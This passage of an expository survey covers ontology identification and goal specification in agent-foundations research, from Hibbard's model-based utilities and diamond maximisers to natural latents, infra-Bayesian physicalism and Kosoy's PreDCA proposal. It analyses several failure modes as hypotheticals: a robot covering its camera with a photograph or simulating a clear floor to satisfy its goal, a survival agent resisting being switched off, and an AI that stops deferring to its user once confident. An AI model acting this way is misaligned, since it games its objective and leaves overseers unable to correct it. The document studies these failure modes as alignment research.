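Programmers already use a form of this approach for coding agents that edit their own code. A common method keeps a family tree of versions and develops those with the highest scores on programming tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, find that a version's own score is a poor guide to how well it can improve itself, so they estimate this ability from its descendants' scores instead. For example, a version that scores 60 but whose descendants average 58 would rank below one that scores 55 and whose descendants average 64. Judging a successor by its descendants comes closer to what a tiling agent needs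 to know, but the scores measure programming skill, so a descendant with a different goal could do just as well on the tests.

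## Utility functions defined on things in the outside world

Several of the robots in the previous section had a utility function that gave 1 whenever the floor was clear. No robot can apply that function directly, because it receives only camera images. The designer has to specify how to infer the state of the floor from the robot's history, and the specification has to keep working as the robot's model of the world improves.

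### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard proposes that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the states of that model. He illustrates this with his dogs, which are out of sight. Because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases that judgement on his mental model, although he built the model from observations. A film on television shows him false events, but he knows they are make-believe, so they don't change his beliefs about the dogs.

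In Hibbard's formal version, a model is a program that can use random numbers. Given a history h, the agent adopts the program q with the highest value of

P(h | q) × 2^(−length(q)),

where P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h in response to the actions. Suppose one program prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, while a program that tosses a fair coin gives them 0.125. The agent adopts the biased program if the two are equally long. If the biased program is one bit longer, its weight halves and the agent adopts the fair coin.

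The program also has internal states that the agent can't see. Let z be a possible sequence of them. The utility of a history is an average over these sequences:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

If all that matters is whether the floor is clear, and a clear floor is worth 1, then u(h) is the probability that the floor is clear, given everything the robot has done and seen.

Suppose this probability is 0.1 and the camera is right 95 percent of the time. If the robot looks and sees a clear floor, the probability rises to 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or about 0.68. But if it first tapes a photograph of a clear floor over the lens, it will see a clear floor whether or not there are boxes, so the image provides no evidence and the probability stays at 0.1. If it instead lifts the boxes, which works nine times out of ten, the probability becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. The robot therefore lifts the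 boxes. For this to work, the model has to cover actions as well as observations, because a model of the images alone couldn't distinguish a clear floor from a photograph that the robot had put up itself.

Hibbard supports the proposal with two small examples but doesn't prove that it works for any broad class of agents. The proposal also depends on the agent's model being right. Levine mentions a pizza drone whose map is mislabelled, so the world doesn't behave as its model predicts. A robot that had never experimented with covering its lens might have a model in which the camera is always accurate, and putting the photograph over the lens would then raise its utility. Adopting a single program as the model adds to this risk, because if the evidence favours "the camera works" over "something is covering the camera" by 51 to 49, the agent treats the first hypothesis as certain.

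### The goal has to be written before the model exists

Hibbard acknowledges a drawback of his method, which is that the designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model. This doesn't matter in chess, because the designer can program the complete model in advance. If nobody knows anything about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. The physical world falls between these cases, because the designer knows that it contains floors, boxes and people, but not how the agent will represent them.

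The designer therefore writes a specification for the agent to match against whatever structures its model turns out to contain. To specify a particular person, for example, the designer might supply a name, an address, a physical description and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking.

A wrong match may be worse than no match. A thousand pictures labelled "clear floor" fit the floor being clear, but they also fit "whatever makes the camera show a clear floor", and under that second reading the photograph trick would be worthwhile again. More training helps only if it distinguishes between them. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concerns two utility functions that have the same optimal policies in every training environment but diverge substantially elsewhere. If training guarantees only a capable agent that does well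 in those environments, the agent may pursue the wrong function and do very badly by the intended one in new situations. The two readings of "clear floor" are such a pair if nobody ever covers the lens during training.

### Counting diamonds

Soares uses a simple goal to separate this difficulty from disputes about what people value. He scores agents on how much diamond they create, by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms and adding up the count over time. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) poses the same task for an agent with vast computing power, and chose diamond because its physical definition seems crisp. Yet this definition also counts some carbon that isn't diamond. In each molecule of the gas neopentane, one of the five carbon atoms is bonded to the other four, so a fifth of the carbon in the gas counts as diamond.

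The problem of reading such a score off a model is called ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. AIXI models each possible environment as a Turing machine that takes in actions and prints observations. Designers know what the printed bits mean because they correspond to the bits from the camera, but they know nothing about the rest of the machine. It may contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the laboratory, but nobody has a general rule for finding the carbon atoms in an arbitrary program.

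Yudkowsky gives an extreme case in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment. A program might predict the camera's images by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out what the camera will show next. A utility function that counts the diamonds in the laboratory would then have to locate that civilisation in the simulation and decode its thoughts, which would work only if the civilisation had already estimated the number.

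One remedy is to allow only hypotheses in a format that the designers understand. Yudkowsky imagines a variant called AIXI-atomic, in which every hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms. Each atom is a record with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 records whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 records.

AIXI-atomic goes wrong when it sees the results of quantum experiments, because none of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe. The simplest remaining explanation is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the camera shows. AIXI-atomic would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and it isn't clear what it would do in ours. An agent that gives quantum universes no probability behaves exactly like one that considers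 them all equally good, so in effect AIXI-atomic values only diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms.

A sensible agent would instead decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding and knows of no formula for it. Soares expects an accurate quantum model to contain something that corresponds to atoms, but he expects the mapping to be convoluted and have many edge cases. Carbon-14, for example, forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Someone who wrote the definition before neutrons were discovered couldn't have decided whether carbon-14 counts. Learning more physics wouldn't answer the question, because the answer depends on why anyone wanted diamonds. Yudkowsky compares it to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person.

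If translating a goal depends on values in this way, it is hard to see how a machine could learn to do it from facts alone. *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks where a method trained only on people's answers to objective questions would get the information about our values that it needs to succeed. The agent could ask its programmers about each doubtful case, but it would need a definition of "programmer", and a change in its model of physics could break that definition too.

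One commenter on the Arbital article thinks the problem is mostly an artefact of the example, because nobody expects to hand-code a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter argues that an agent that learned what a programmer is from experience could use the same method again under a new physical theory, or its idea of a programmer would adjust along with its other beliefs. This is a good reply to the worry about new physics, since chemists could still identify carbon after physicists discovered quarks. It doesn't help with a learned concept that was wrong from the start, such as one that refers to the camera image. The commenter also accepts that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

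### De Blanc's translation algorithm

An agent can change its ontology without discovering new physics, for example by finding a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an explicit procedure for translating a utility function from the old ontology to the new one, for models with a finite number of states.

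Each model has a table T for each action, giving the probability of each next state from each current state, and a table A, giving the probability of each observation in each state. Use the subscript 0 for the old model, on which the designer defined the utility function U, and 1 for the new one. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take a function φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a function ψ that does the same in the other direction.
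2. For each action, predict its result in the new model by a detour. Translate the new state into old states with φ, apply the old table, and translate the result back with ψ. Compare this prediction with the new model's own table. Then do the same in reverse.
3. Compare the observations that each model predicts with those that the other predicts after translation.
4. Measure every mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as one becomes a worse guide to the other. Adjust φ and ψ to make the total as small as possible.
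5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

The method searches for the closest match between the two models, comparing states only by how they behave and not by their names.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right, and its goal is to be at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program started from random values and improved them step by step. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the new ends with the old ends, new location 2 with old location 2, and new location 4 with old location 3. It split the new middle location almost evenly, with probability 0.503 for old location 2 and 0.496 for old location 3.

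Even the best match is imperfect, as the detour through the old model shows. Suppose the agent is in the new middle location and moves right, which in the new model always takes it to location 4. In the old model, the agent starts in location 2 or 3 with roughly equal probability and moves to location 3 or to the right end. The best ψ sends old location 3 to new location 4 with probability 0.715. The detour therefore assigns a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.36 to location 4, the correct answer, and almost half to the right end.

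This makes no difference for de Blanc's goal, as the table shows, but it would matter if the agent's goal were to stand in old location 3.

| Old goal | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Old location 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The designer might have chosen location 3 in the old corridor because it was two steps from the left end, or because it was one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits location 3 and the second fits location 4. The algorithm gives full utility to location 4 and half to location 3, but neither model records which description the designer had in mind.

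The choice is arbitrary for features that never affect what the agent observes. Suppose the old and new models both include a sealed crate that is always full or always empty, and no action can reveal which. Swapping "full" and "empty" in φ and ψ leaves every term in the total unchanged. If the designer valued a full crate, the algorithm is as likely to produce an agent that values an empty crate as one that values a full crate.

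De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The method found several local optima, pairs of functions that no small adjustment could improve, so the translated goal can depend on where the search began. It also assumes the agent's sensors and motors stay the same.

### The pointers problem

People's goals also refer to things they can't observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth describes a person's utility function as a function of latent variables, which are the parts of a world model that the person infers rather than senses. Trees, atoms and other people's happiness are all latent variables. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. That person wants the friend to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied by a false report.

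The pointers problem is to work out what each latent variable in a person's model of the world refers to in reality, if anything, and to define "refers to". Wentworth's hard case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. A machine that uses this person's model will predict the world badly, but a better model contains no ghosts, so the person's utility function is undefined there. Observing the person's behaviour doesn't fully solve the problem, because behaviour depends on the person's estimates of the latent variables and can't reveal preferences about things the person's choices never affect.

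The same difficulty affects attempts to learn a goal by asking people. Suppose a machine shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where nobody reports them. The machine may then conclude that the person only wants to keep mass killings out of the news.

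Wentworth still expects some latent variables to correspond to real patterns. Examining one tree provides information about other trees, and an alien with a very different model could discover that too. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that anyone who knows the variable learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. This condition is called mediation.

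Alice wants a guarantee that her variable can be computed from Bob's, whichever one he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that it can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable. It is sufficient because anything that can be determined from each of them alone is information they share, and Bob's variable contains all the information they share. A variable that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent.

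Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is a good example, because any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it, and once it is known, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about a distant one. De Blanc introduced his problem with an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and then replaces classical physics with quantum physics. If both theories make the same predictions about two chunks of the gas, and the quantum model explains what the chunks have in common, the agent can recover the temperature from the quantum model.

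The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Either batch will usually show whether heads or tails is more common. Someone who has seen only one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

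But these are averages over the situations the agents expect, and an agent pursuing a goal may create unusual ones. If a machine heats one side of the container and cools the other, the gas no longer has a single temperature, and the old goal is ambiguous again. Many pairs of observables have no useful natural latent at all. Where one exists, the theorem guarantees that a translation is possible, but the agents still have to find it.

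*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 post, criticizes work on natural latents for reusing a few examples, such as gases, dogs and trees, and for connecting the mathematics to them too loosely. It proposes a wider set of examples, including monogamy, consciousness, and individual things such as a particular ball or dog. The individual things are relevant here because a survival goal must refer to an individual, not just to a category as a goal about diamond does.

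### When the goal refers to the agent

"My hardware", "my memory" and "still running" are also terms in a model. Suppose the storeroom robot is a survival agent, which must keep its original program in its memory. In its first model, the memory is a numbered row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. It later learns that each cell stores an electric charge that leaks, and that the hardware reads any charge above a threshold as 1. It also learns that a controller keeps moving data between cells to spread the wear, so "cell 7" isn't a fixed piece of matter. The robot then has to decide whether its program is intact while half of it is being moved, or while a leaking charge is just above the threshold. These questions resemble the one about carbon-14, but they can arise when the robot reads a hardware manual, without any new physics.

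The translation may even reverse the goal's purpose. If the robot decides that its program survives wherever the same sequence of symbols exists, it can engrave the code on a steel plate, store it safely and let the computer rust. If it decides that survival requires continuous electrical activity, it will resist being switched off overnight. The designer may have intended neither interpretation, and a model in which the computer was only "on" or "destroyed" couldn't distinguish between them.

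*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) treats simple reduction, multiple realizability and incommensurability as separate topics. Something is multiply realizable if different physical arrangements can all count as it. For example, memory can store the same data as charge, magnetism or holes in a card. A survival goal therefore has to specify which arrangements count as memory and which memory in the world is the robot's own.

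De Blanc's algorithm is poorly suited to this task. It keeps the sensors and motors fixed and translates everything else, but an embedded agent's sensors and motors also need translating. The algorithm also relies partly on matching observations. Suppose the old model has the states "running" and "destroyed", and the new one adds "suspended", in which the computer is off but could be restarted. The robot would observe nothing in either the suspended or the destroyed state, so only the possibility of a restart can distinguish them. If φ divided "suspended" equally between the old states, its utility would be halfway between theirs, even though nobody had chosen that value.

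The robot seems to have one advantage over a diamond maximiser. It could define its hardware as the physical cause of its next action. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that an agent might identify its programmers as the causes of its code, and he considers defining diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. However, the causes of the robot's next action also include the power station and the engineers who built the robot, so the definition needs a further rule about where the agent ends. This is the same problem as Soares's question of how to locate an agent in the environment that computes it, which has no accepted answer.

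Even a robot whose only goal is a clear floor has to identify itself in its model of the world, because it must predict what its arms will do and what would happen if a box hit its computer. But its mistakes about itself are factual. If it is wrong about which computer runs it, its predictions will sometimes fail, and it can correct the mistake as long as it survives. An agent whose goal is to survive can also be wrong about what counts as surviving. That mistake may never make a prediction fail, in which case the agent has no evidence that anything needs correcting.

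## Utility functions defined on which computations the universe runs

A designer who wants an agent to make diamonds has to define diamond in some theory of physics, and the agent may later replace that theory with a better one. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that keeps the goal fixed while the physics changes. Each hypothesis can describe the physical world in its own terms, such as atoms, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of yet. The agent's loss (the negative of its utility) depends on what all the hypotheses have in common, roughly which programs the universe runs and what they output. Kosoy and Appel call these the facts about computations that physics makes manifest.

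Kosoy and Appel reject the simpler plan of giving each hypothesis a rule for translating its physical states into the things the goal is about. They argue that this translation would be another bridge rule, like the rules that connect a physical model to an agent's observations, and would cause similar problems. For example, once a hypothesis contains a translation into paperclips, it takes only a few more bits to add that electromagnetism doubles in strength if every paperclip is red, so an agent that favours short descriptions would take this absurd idea fairly seriously.

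### Beliefs as sets of distributions

An embedded agent can't hold a complete description of its world, so an infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It judges each option by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set.

Suppose the storeroom robot knows only that the chance of a box falling from a certain shelf is between 0.1 and 0.4. If it walks under the shelf and a box falls, the loss is 10. Going round always means a loss of 3. The worst expected loss from walking under the shelf is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the robot goes round. If it had used the midpoint of the range, 0.25, it would have expected a loss of 2.5 and walked under the shelf.

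In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that averaging can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose the even-numbered bits in a sequence follow a simple pattern and the odd-numbered ones don't. An ordinary Bayesian agent might treat the odd bits as fair coin flips when only a third of them are ones. Because none of its hypotheses is right about the odd bits, it may never settle on the correct pattern for the even bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can make no assumptions about the odd bits. If the true distribution is in the set of distributions it considers, the agent's expected loss is no higher than the worst case it planned for.

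Wyeth and Hutter also assumed the worst distribution in a set when they interpreted missing probability as ignorance. Kosoy and Appel's sets include probability assignments that add up to less than one, and removing some probability from any member of a set gives another member.

### The bridge transform

The agent's uncertainty covers mathematics as well as physics. Given a finite list of programs with one-bit outputs, a computational universe is an assignment of an output to every program on the list, so ten programs give 1,024 computational universes. Only one contains all the right answers, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which. Programs that never finish also receive an arbitrary output, which is harmless because no observation could contradict it.

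Let Γ be the set of computational universes and Φ the set of possible physical states, where a state can be the entire history of a universe. A hypothesis specifies Φ and a set of distributions over pairs of one member of Γ and one member of Φ. For example, if a computer is about to print the product of two large numbers, the robot may be unsure about both the product and the digits that will appear on the screen, but it expects them to match.

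Kosoy and Appel use this connection to decide which programs run. A universe runs a program if the physical world would have been different if the program's output had been different. The bridge transform makes this precise. It adds a set α to each pair of a computational universe y and a physical state x, where α contains the computational universes that the physical facts leave open. The universe runs a program if every member of α gives that program the same output.

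The transform includes every distribution over the triples (y, α, x) that passes two tests:

1. The computational universe y always belongs to α.
2. Choose any rule for replacing each y with another computational universe. Apply it while leaving α and x unchanged, delete the cases in which the new y is outside α, and then ignore α. The result must belong to the original hypothesis.

The second test means that changing a computation's output never contradicts the hypothesis when the physical facts do not determine that output.

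The simplest example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp that turns green or red. The hypothesis leaves the output completely open and gives these probabilities for the lamp:

| Program's output | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the universe doesn't run the program, α contains both outputs. The probability that the program is not run and the lamp is green can't exceed 0.7, because the second test allows us to change every output to 0. It also can't exceed 0.4, because we could instead change every output to 1. The limit is therefore 0.4. The same reasoning gives a limit of 0.3 for a red lamp. The upper probability that the program is not run, meaning the highest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to this, is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

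The remaining 0.3 is the total variation distance between the two rows of the table:

(|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6|) / 2 = 0.3.

Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two outputs, the upper probability that it is not run equals one minus this distance. The table could be produced by a mechanism that does not run the program 70 percent of the time, and in those cases turns the lamp green with probability 4/7. The other 30 percent of the time, it runs the program and shows green for 0 and red for 1. The lamp is then green with probability 0.7 × 4/7 + 0.3 = 0.7 if the output is 0, and 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 if it is 1.

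If the lamp always displayed the output, the distance would be 1 and the universe would certainly run the program. If the two rows were identical, the distance would be 0 and the program might not run at all. But we can never conclude from the transform that a program doesn't run, because a more detailed description of the same world might include a hidden process that runs it. The main consequence is the monotonicity principle, covered in the next section, which requires that running more computations never makes an outcome worse.

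The method fails if the hypothesis contains only one distribution. Suppose the program outputs 0 for certain in that distribution. Changing the output to 1 contradicts the hypothesis, so every distribution in which the program doesn't run fails the second test. The program therefore counts as running even if the lamp doesn't depend on it.

To solve this, the agent has to have no single probability for a program's output, which is a stronger kind of uncertainty than giving 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. If the program never ran, changing its output to 0 in every case should be consistent with the hypothesis. But that change gives 0 a probability of 1, and a hypothesis with ordinary probabilities allows only one half. Nearly every program would therefore count as running.

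### How the agent finds itself and chooses a policy

The agent's own program, G, takes a history and outputs an action, so the list can include what G does for each possible history. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that might see a red room and then raise its left or right hand. If the physical world in a hypothesis depends on which hand G would raise after seeing a red room, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent finds its observations by looking for its own program, so the hypothesis doesn't need a separate bridge rule.

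This lets the theory represent the robot's destruction directly. After a box crushes the only computer running G, nothing physical depends on what G would do next, so the universe doesn't have to run G on any longer history. Hypotheses therefore don't need a halting clause, and needing one was one of the difficulties in the anvil problem.

To evaluate a policy, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis and ignores the physical states, which may differ from one hypothesis to another. It combines the results using the prior probabilities of the hypotheses. It then keeps only the cases in which G acts as the policy requires, and finds the highest expected loss among them:

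Loss(π) = max E[L(y, α)], over the distributions consistent with policy π.

The best policy has the lowest such loss. Because the hypotheses leave G's output open, there are still distributions in which the agent takes the $5, which avoids the division by zero in Demski and Garrabrant's $5 and $10 example.

Someone might also run G on an invented history, so that it seems to remember things that never happened. If the agent had to plan for such cases, it could never rely on its memory and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the policy only to histories that the universe has run from the beginning, with the actions that G would have taken. The agent's computer must also have worked correctly throughout. They call this definition tentative.

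The history has to be continuous, but the hardware can change. If the company switches the robot off overnight and restarts its program on a new computer with its memories intact, the same history continues. As in the policy test of identity, a faster program counts as G if it is known to give the same outputs, but a program with a bug fix does not count as G.

This kind of utility function counts exact copies only once. Kosoy argues that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is less clear how many copies are running on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, or on one with thicker wires. Two robots running G count separately only when their histories differ. The agent therefore has no reason to fill the storeroom with identical computers, whereas it would have one if its utility were the number of surviving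 copies.

Kosoy and Appel also prove that, in the standard Cartesian setting, a selfish physicalist agent has the same loss under each policy as a Cartesian agent, provided that nothing simulates the physicalist agent on histories that don't occur. But there is no physicalist AIXI, because the theory locates an agent by its source code and AIXI is uncomputable.

### Writing the loss function

The theory allows many loss functions, and Kosoy and Appel show how to construct several. The simplest is for a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences. The designer starts with an ordinary loss L(d) for each complete history d up to a fixed final step. The universe may run G on several histories, some of which end early. The physicalist loss is

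min over experienced histories h of [max over complete histories d that begin with h of L(d)].

Suppose the universe runs one copy of the robot through a complete history with a loss of 4. It also runs a second copy, with different experiences, until a box crushes it. The complete histories that could have followed have losses between 2 and 9, so the second copy counts as a loss of 9, the worst of these. The total loss is the smaller of the two, 4. Without the first copy, it would be 9. The earlier stages of each history also count as experienced, but they never lower the total loss, because a shorter history has all the continuations of the longer one and possibly worse ones.

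The robot's end therefore has the same value as the worst thing that could have happened to it afterwards, as in Wyeth and Hutter's ignorance reading. Counting only the best-off copy is a separate choice. Kosoy and Appel call the construction somewhat arbitrary, and the histories could be combined in other ways.

To write a goal about things the agent can't observe, the designer supplies two rules. A transition program T gives the next state of the world from the current state, the agent's action and an unspecified outside influence. An observation rule gives what the agent sees in each state. A sequence of states counts as real only if the universe runs G on the matching observations and runs T at every step with matching results. The loss is then that of the best real sequence when it is completed in the worst possible way.

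For example, the states could include whether a box is behind a pillar, where the robot's camera can't see it. Two worlds can then have different losses even if the robot observes the same things in both, which is impossible for a utility function on observations. In a variant, T doesn't take the agent's action as an input. The agent then affects the loss only through the connection between its choices and the states on which the universe runs T.

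The third construction is for an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in Conway's Game of Life. The relevant computations now work out a cell's state from earlier cells. A region of the grid's history counts as real if the universe runs these computations for every cell in it and gets matching results. The region must also include all the earlier cells that affect its cells. A glider fits in a 3-by-3 square, so a region with a glider at step 10 may need a 23-by-23 square of cells at step 0. The loss is calculated from the best real region, using the worst case for the rest of the grid.

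A laptop that runs the Game of Life in a world of quantum fields also runs these computations, so its gliders count toward utility even though the universe itself isn't a grid. Kosoy's earlier intelligence metric required a fixed code for reading any universe as a grid of cells. The bridge transform now replaces that code.

A diamond maximiser works in much the same way. The designer chooses a theory of physics in which diamond has a definition, such as classical chemistry or a simple version of quantum mechanics, and writes a program that simulates it. A history containing diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the simulation that produces it. Definitions of diamond from two theories might agree in our universe but differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel don't think either would be the right one.

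Unlike AIXI-atomic, a physicalist agent can believe in any physics and still have a loss function that refers to classical atoms. But diamonds in a quantum world count only if that world runs the classical simulation, and Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that a hypothesis may not include the relevant computations. A classical theory only approximates real crystals, so it isn't obvious that a crystal runs the designer's exact program.

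The constructions also leave open how to define the loss if the designer's theory of physics involves chance. They test whether the universe runs a program whose next state is either definite or determined by an unspecified outside influence. A theory in which an atom decays with probability one half fits neither case. A designer could treat the decay as an outside influence, but the loss would then ignore its probability.

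Quantum mechanics raises a further problem, because it doesn't describe the world with an ordinary distribution over physical states. Kosoy has since outlined a hypothesis in which every possible measurement has a definite result. Each measurement follows the standard quantum probabilities, but the hypothesis doesn't specify the correlations between measurements. Kosoy told Filan that this seemed to reproduce the usual predictions, but at that point Kosoy had only sketched the proof, except in some simple cases.

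### What the theory is meant to fix

Kosoy and Appel mainly object that Cartesian agents treat their own observations as specially important in nature. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera and every pixel goes black. For a Cartesian agent, "the laws of physics change when all the pixels are black" is a simple clause to add to a hypothesis. Like the halting clause in the anvil problem, it might add only 20 bits, and nothing the robot has seen so far counts against it.

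In a physicalist hypothesis, the same addition has to pick out one camera from all the matter in the universe. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this would lengthen the hypothesis by about the length of the agent's own source code. For a one-megabyte program that is about 8 million bits, so the agent can ignore the idea.

Bridge rules may also make a Cartesian agent too willing to believe that it is in a simulation. A civilisation in another universe could simulate the robot and write its observations somewhere very easy to describe. If specifying that location takes 100 fewer bits than locating a camera on Earth, the simulation hypothesis gets 2^100 times as much weight. The civilisation could then control what the robot expects and trick it into doing something irreversible. Physicalist hypotheses don't need bridge rules, so the simulation hypothesis loses this advantage. Kosoy and Appel still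 consider such attacks possible, but no longer overwhelmingly likely to succeed.

The theory also lets an agent reason about its own origins. A Cartesian agent takes its existence for granted, so it can't treat its existence as evidence for theories that explain it, such as evolution. A physicalist hypothesis may or may not include the agent. If it doesn't, the agent's policy makes no difference under that hypothesis, so the hypothesis doesn't affect which policy is best. If one hypothesis gives the agent a 90 percent chance of existing and an equally probable one gives it 10 percent, the first has roughly nine times as much influence, other things being equal.

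Finally, because the loss depends on computations, two agents with different cameras and arms can have the same loss function. This makes it easier to define what it means for a machine to share a person's goals. The theory deals with ontology identification by stipulating that goals are always about computations, and Kosoy doesn't claim that the physical states solve the problem. The storeroom company still has to write a program that represents a clear floor, and for most human goals nobody knows how to write such a program.

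### Inferring the user's goal

Kosoy later proposed that a physicalist AI could infer its goal from the programs that make up its users. The original name was PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. The AI follows these steps:

1. In each hypothesis about the universe, it finds its precursors. These are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently.
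2. It rejects hypotheses whose precursors seem to be hostile simulators, and identifies its user among the precursors in the remaining ones.
3. It infers the user's utility function from the program that the user was running before the AI existed.
4. It chooses the policy that is best according to that function, or according to a combination if there are several users.

The engineer who switched on the storeroom robot and the electrician who wired the building are both precursors. Kosoy suggests that the AI identify the user by causal closeness, because a user's actions quickly affect what the AI observes and the AI's actions quickly affect what the user observes. A rough scientific model of people could help exclude non-human agents.

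The third step has to deal with the fact that any behaviour is optimal for some utility function. The method favours functions that are simple and that the agent pursues unusually well. Let K(U) be the length in bits of the shortest description of utility function U, and let p be the probability that a randomly chosen policy does at least as well as the agent's own, according to U. The method gives U a probability proportional to

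2^(−K(U)) / p.

Suppose the utility function "keep the aisles clear" takes 50 bits to describe, and a random policy does as well by it as a certain worker with probability 2^(−80). Its score is then 2^(−50)/2^(−80) = 2^30. The function "do exactly what this worker does" might take 1,000 bits. If random policies with shorter descriptions are more likely, a random policy matches the worker with probability about 2^(−1,000), so this function's score is about 1. The first function therefore scores about a billion times higher.

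The result depends heavily on how random policies are chosen. If each of 10,000 yes-or-no actions were an independent coin flip, the chance of matching the worker would be 2^(−10,000). The function that merely copies the worker would score 2^9,000 and easily get the highest score. Kosoy and Appel suggest favouring simple policies, which avoids this result in the example. But if a worker's habits and mistakes are simple enough, the method may still attribute them to the worker's goals.

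Using the program that ran before the AI existed removes one incentive to manipulate people, because changing a manager's mind afterwards doesn't change the robot's goal. But it also prevents the manager from changing the goal. Kosoy accepts that once the AI is confident it has identified its user, it will defer to that person only as far as the inferred utility function requires. If the inference is wrong, the user may be unable to correct it.

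Several parts of the proposal also need more work. If a hypothesis makes it certain that the engineer builds the robot, it gives the robot no distribution over what would happen otherwise, so the test for precursors cannot be applied. Kosoy suggests using less detailed versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open. When Kosoy set out the proposal, there was no concrete plan for classifying precursors reliably. It is unclear whether people are physicalist agents, and Kosoy has outlined a variant in which the AI gives special status to the user's point of view.

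Kosoy conjectures that a physicalist AI and its user would come to compatible beliefs if they could observe each other closely enough. A simulation that fooled the AI would then have to convince the user too, and the AI might not need to filter out hostile simulators. Nobody has proved this. The conjecture may require the AI and the user to have similar goals, which would make the argument circular, because the method is supposed to produce those similar goals.

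Kosoy renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation, and later renamed it Computational Superimitation after renaming the underlying theory Formal Computational Realism. The proposal is still a theoretical outline without a complete specification or a proof of safety. Kosoy's research programme continues, and *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to a call for applications for research mentorship from January 2026.

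### Is a simulated floor a clear floor?

The most basic objection is to the assumption that only computations matter. Kosoy told Filan that on this view, there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. Filan gave the example of a quantum universe that simulates a classical one and a classical universe that simulates a quantum one, and Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss function can't really distinguish between them. Kosoy thinks some people may find this liberating, since they no longer have to worry about whether they live in a simulation.

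Suppose the storeroom company used the diamond construction for its own goal, with a program that models the room. The robot could run the program on a spare computer with the simulated floor set to clear. Because only the best real history counts, this would lower the loss as much as clearing the actual floor. The company would have good reason to object, since its workers would still be tripping over boxes. But unlike the photograph over the camera, the simulation wouldn't deceive anyone, because the robot would have achieved the goal that the company wrote.

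The risk depends on how detailed the company's model of the room is. Simulating every atom in the room would use far more resources than lifting a few boxes, whereas simulating a grid of empty squares would use almost none. A designer could try to exclude simulations by including more of the surrounding world in the program, but a larger simulation could include that too. This seems to be a serious drawback for goals about particular places and objects. It may matter less for goals about minds, if a simulated person's happiness is as real as anyone else's.

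### Are the facts about computations objective?

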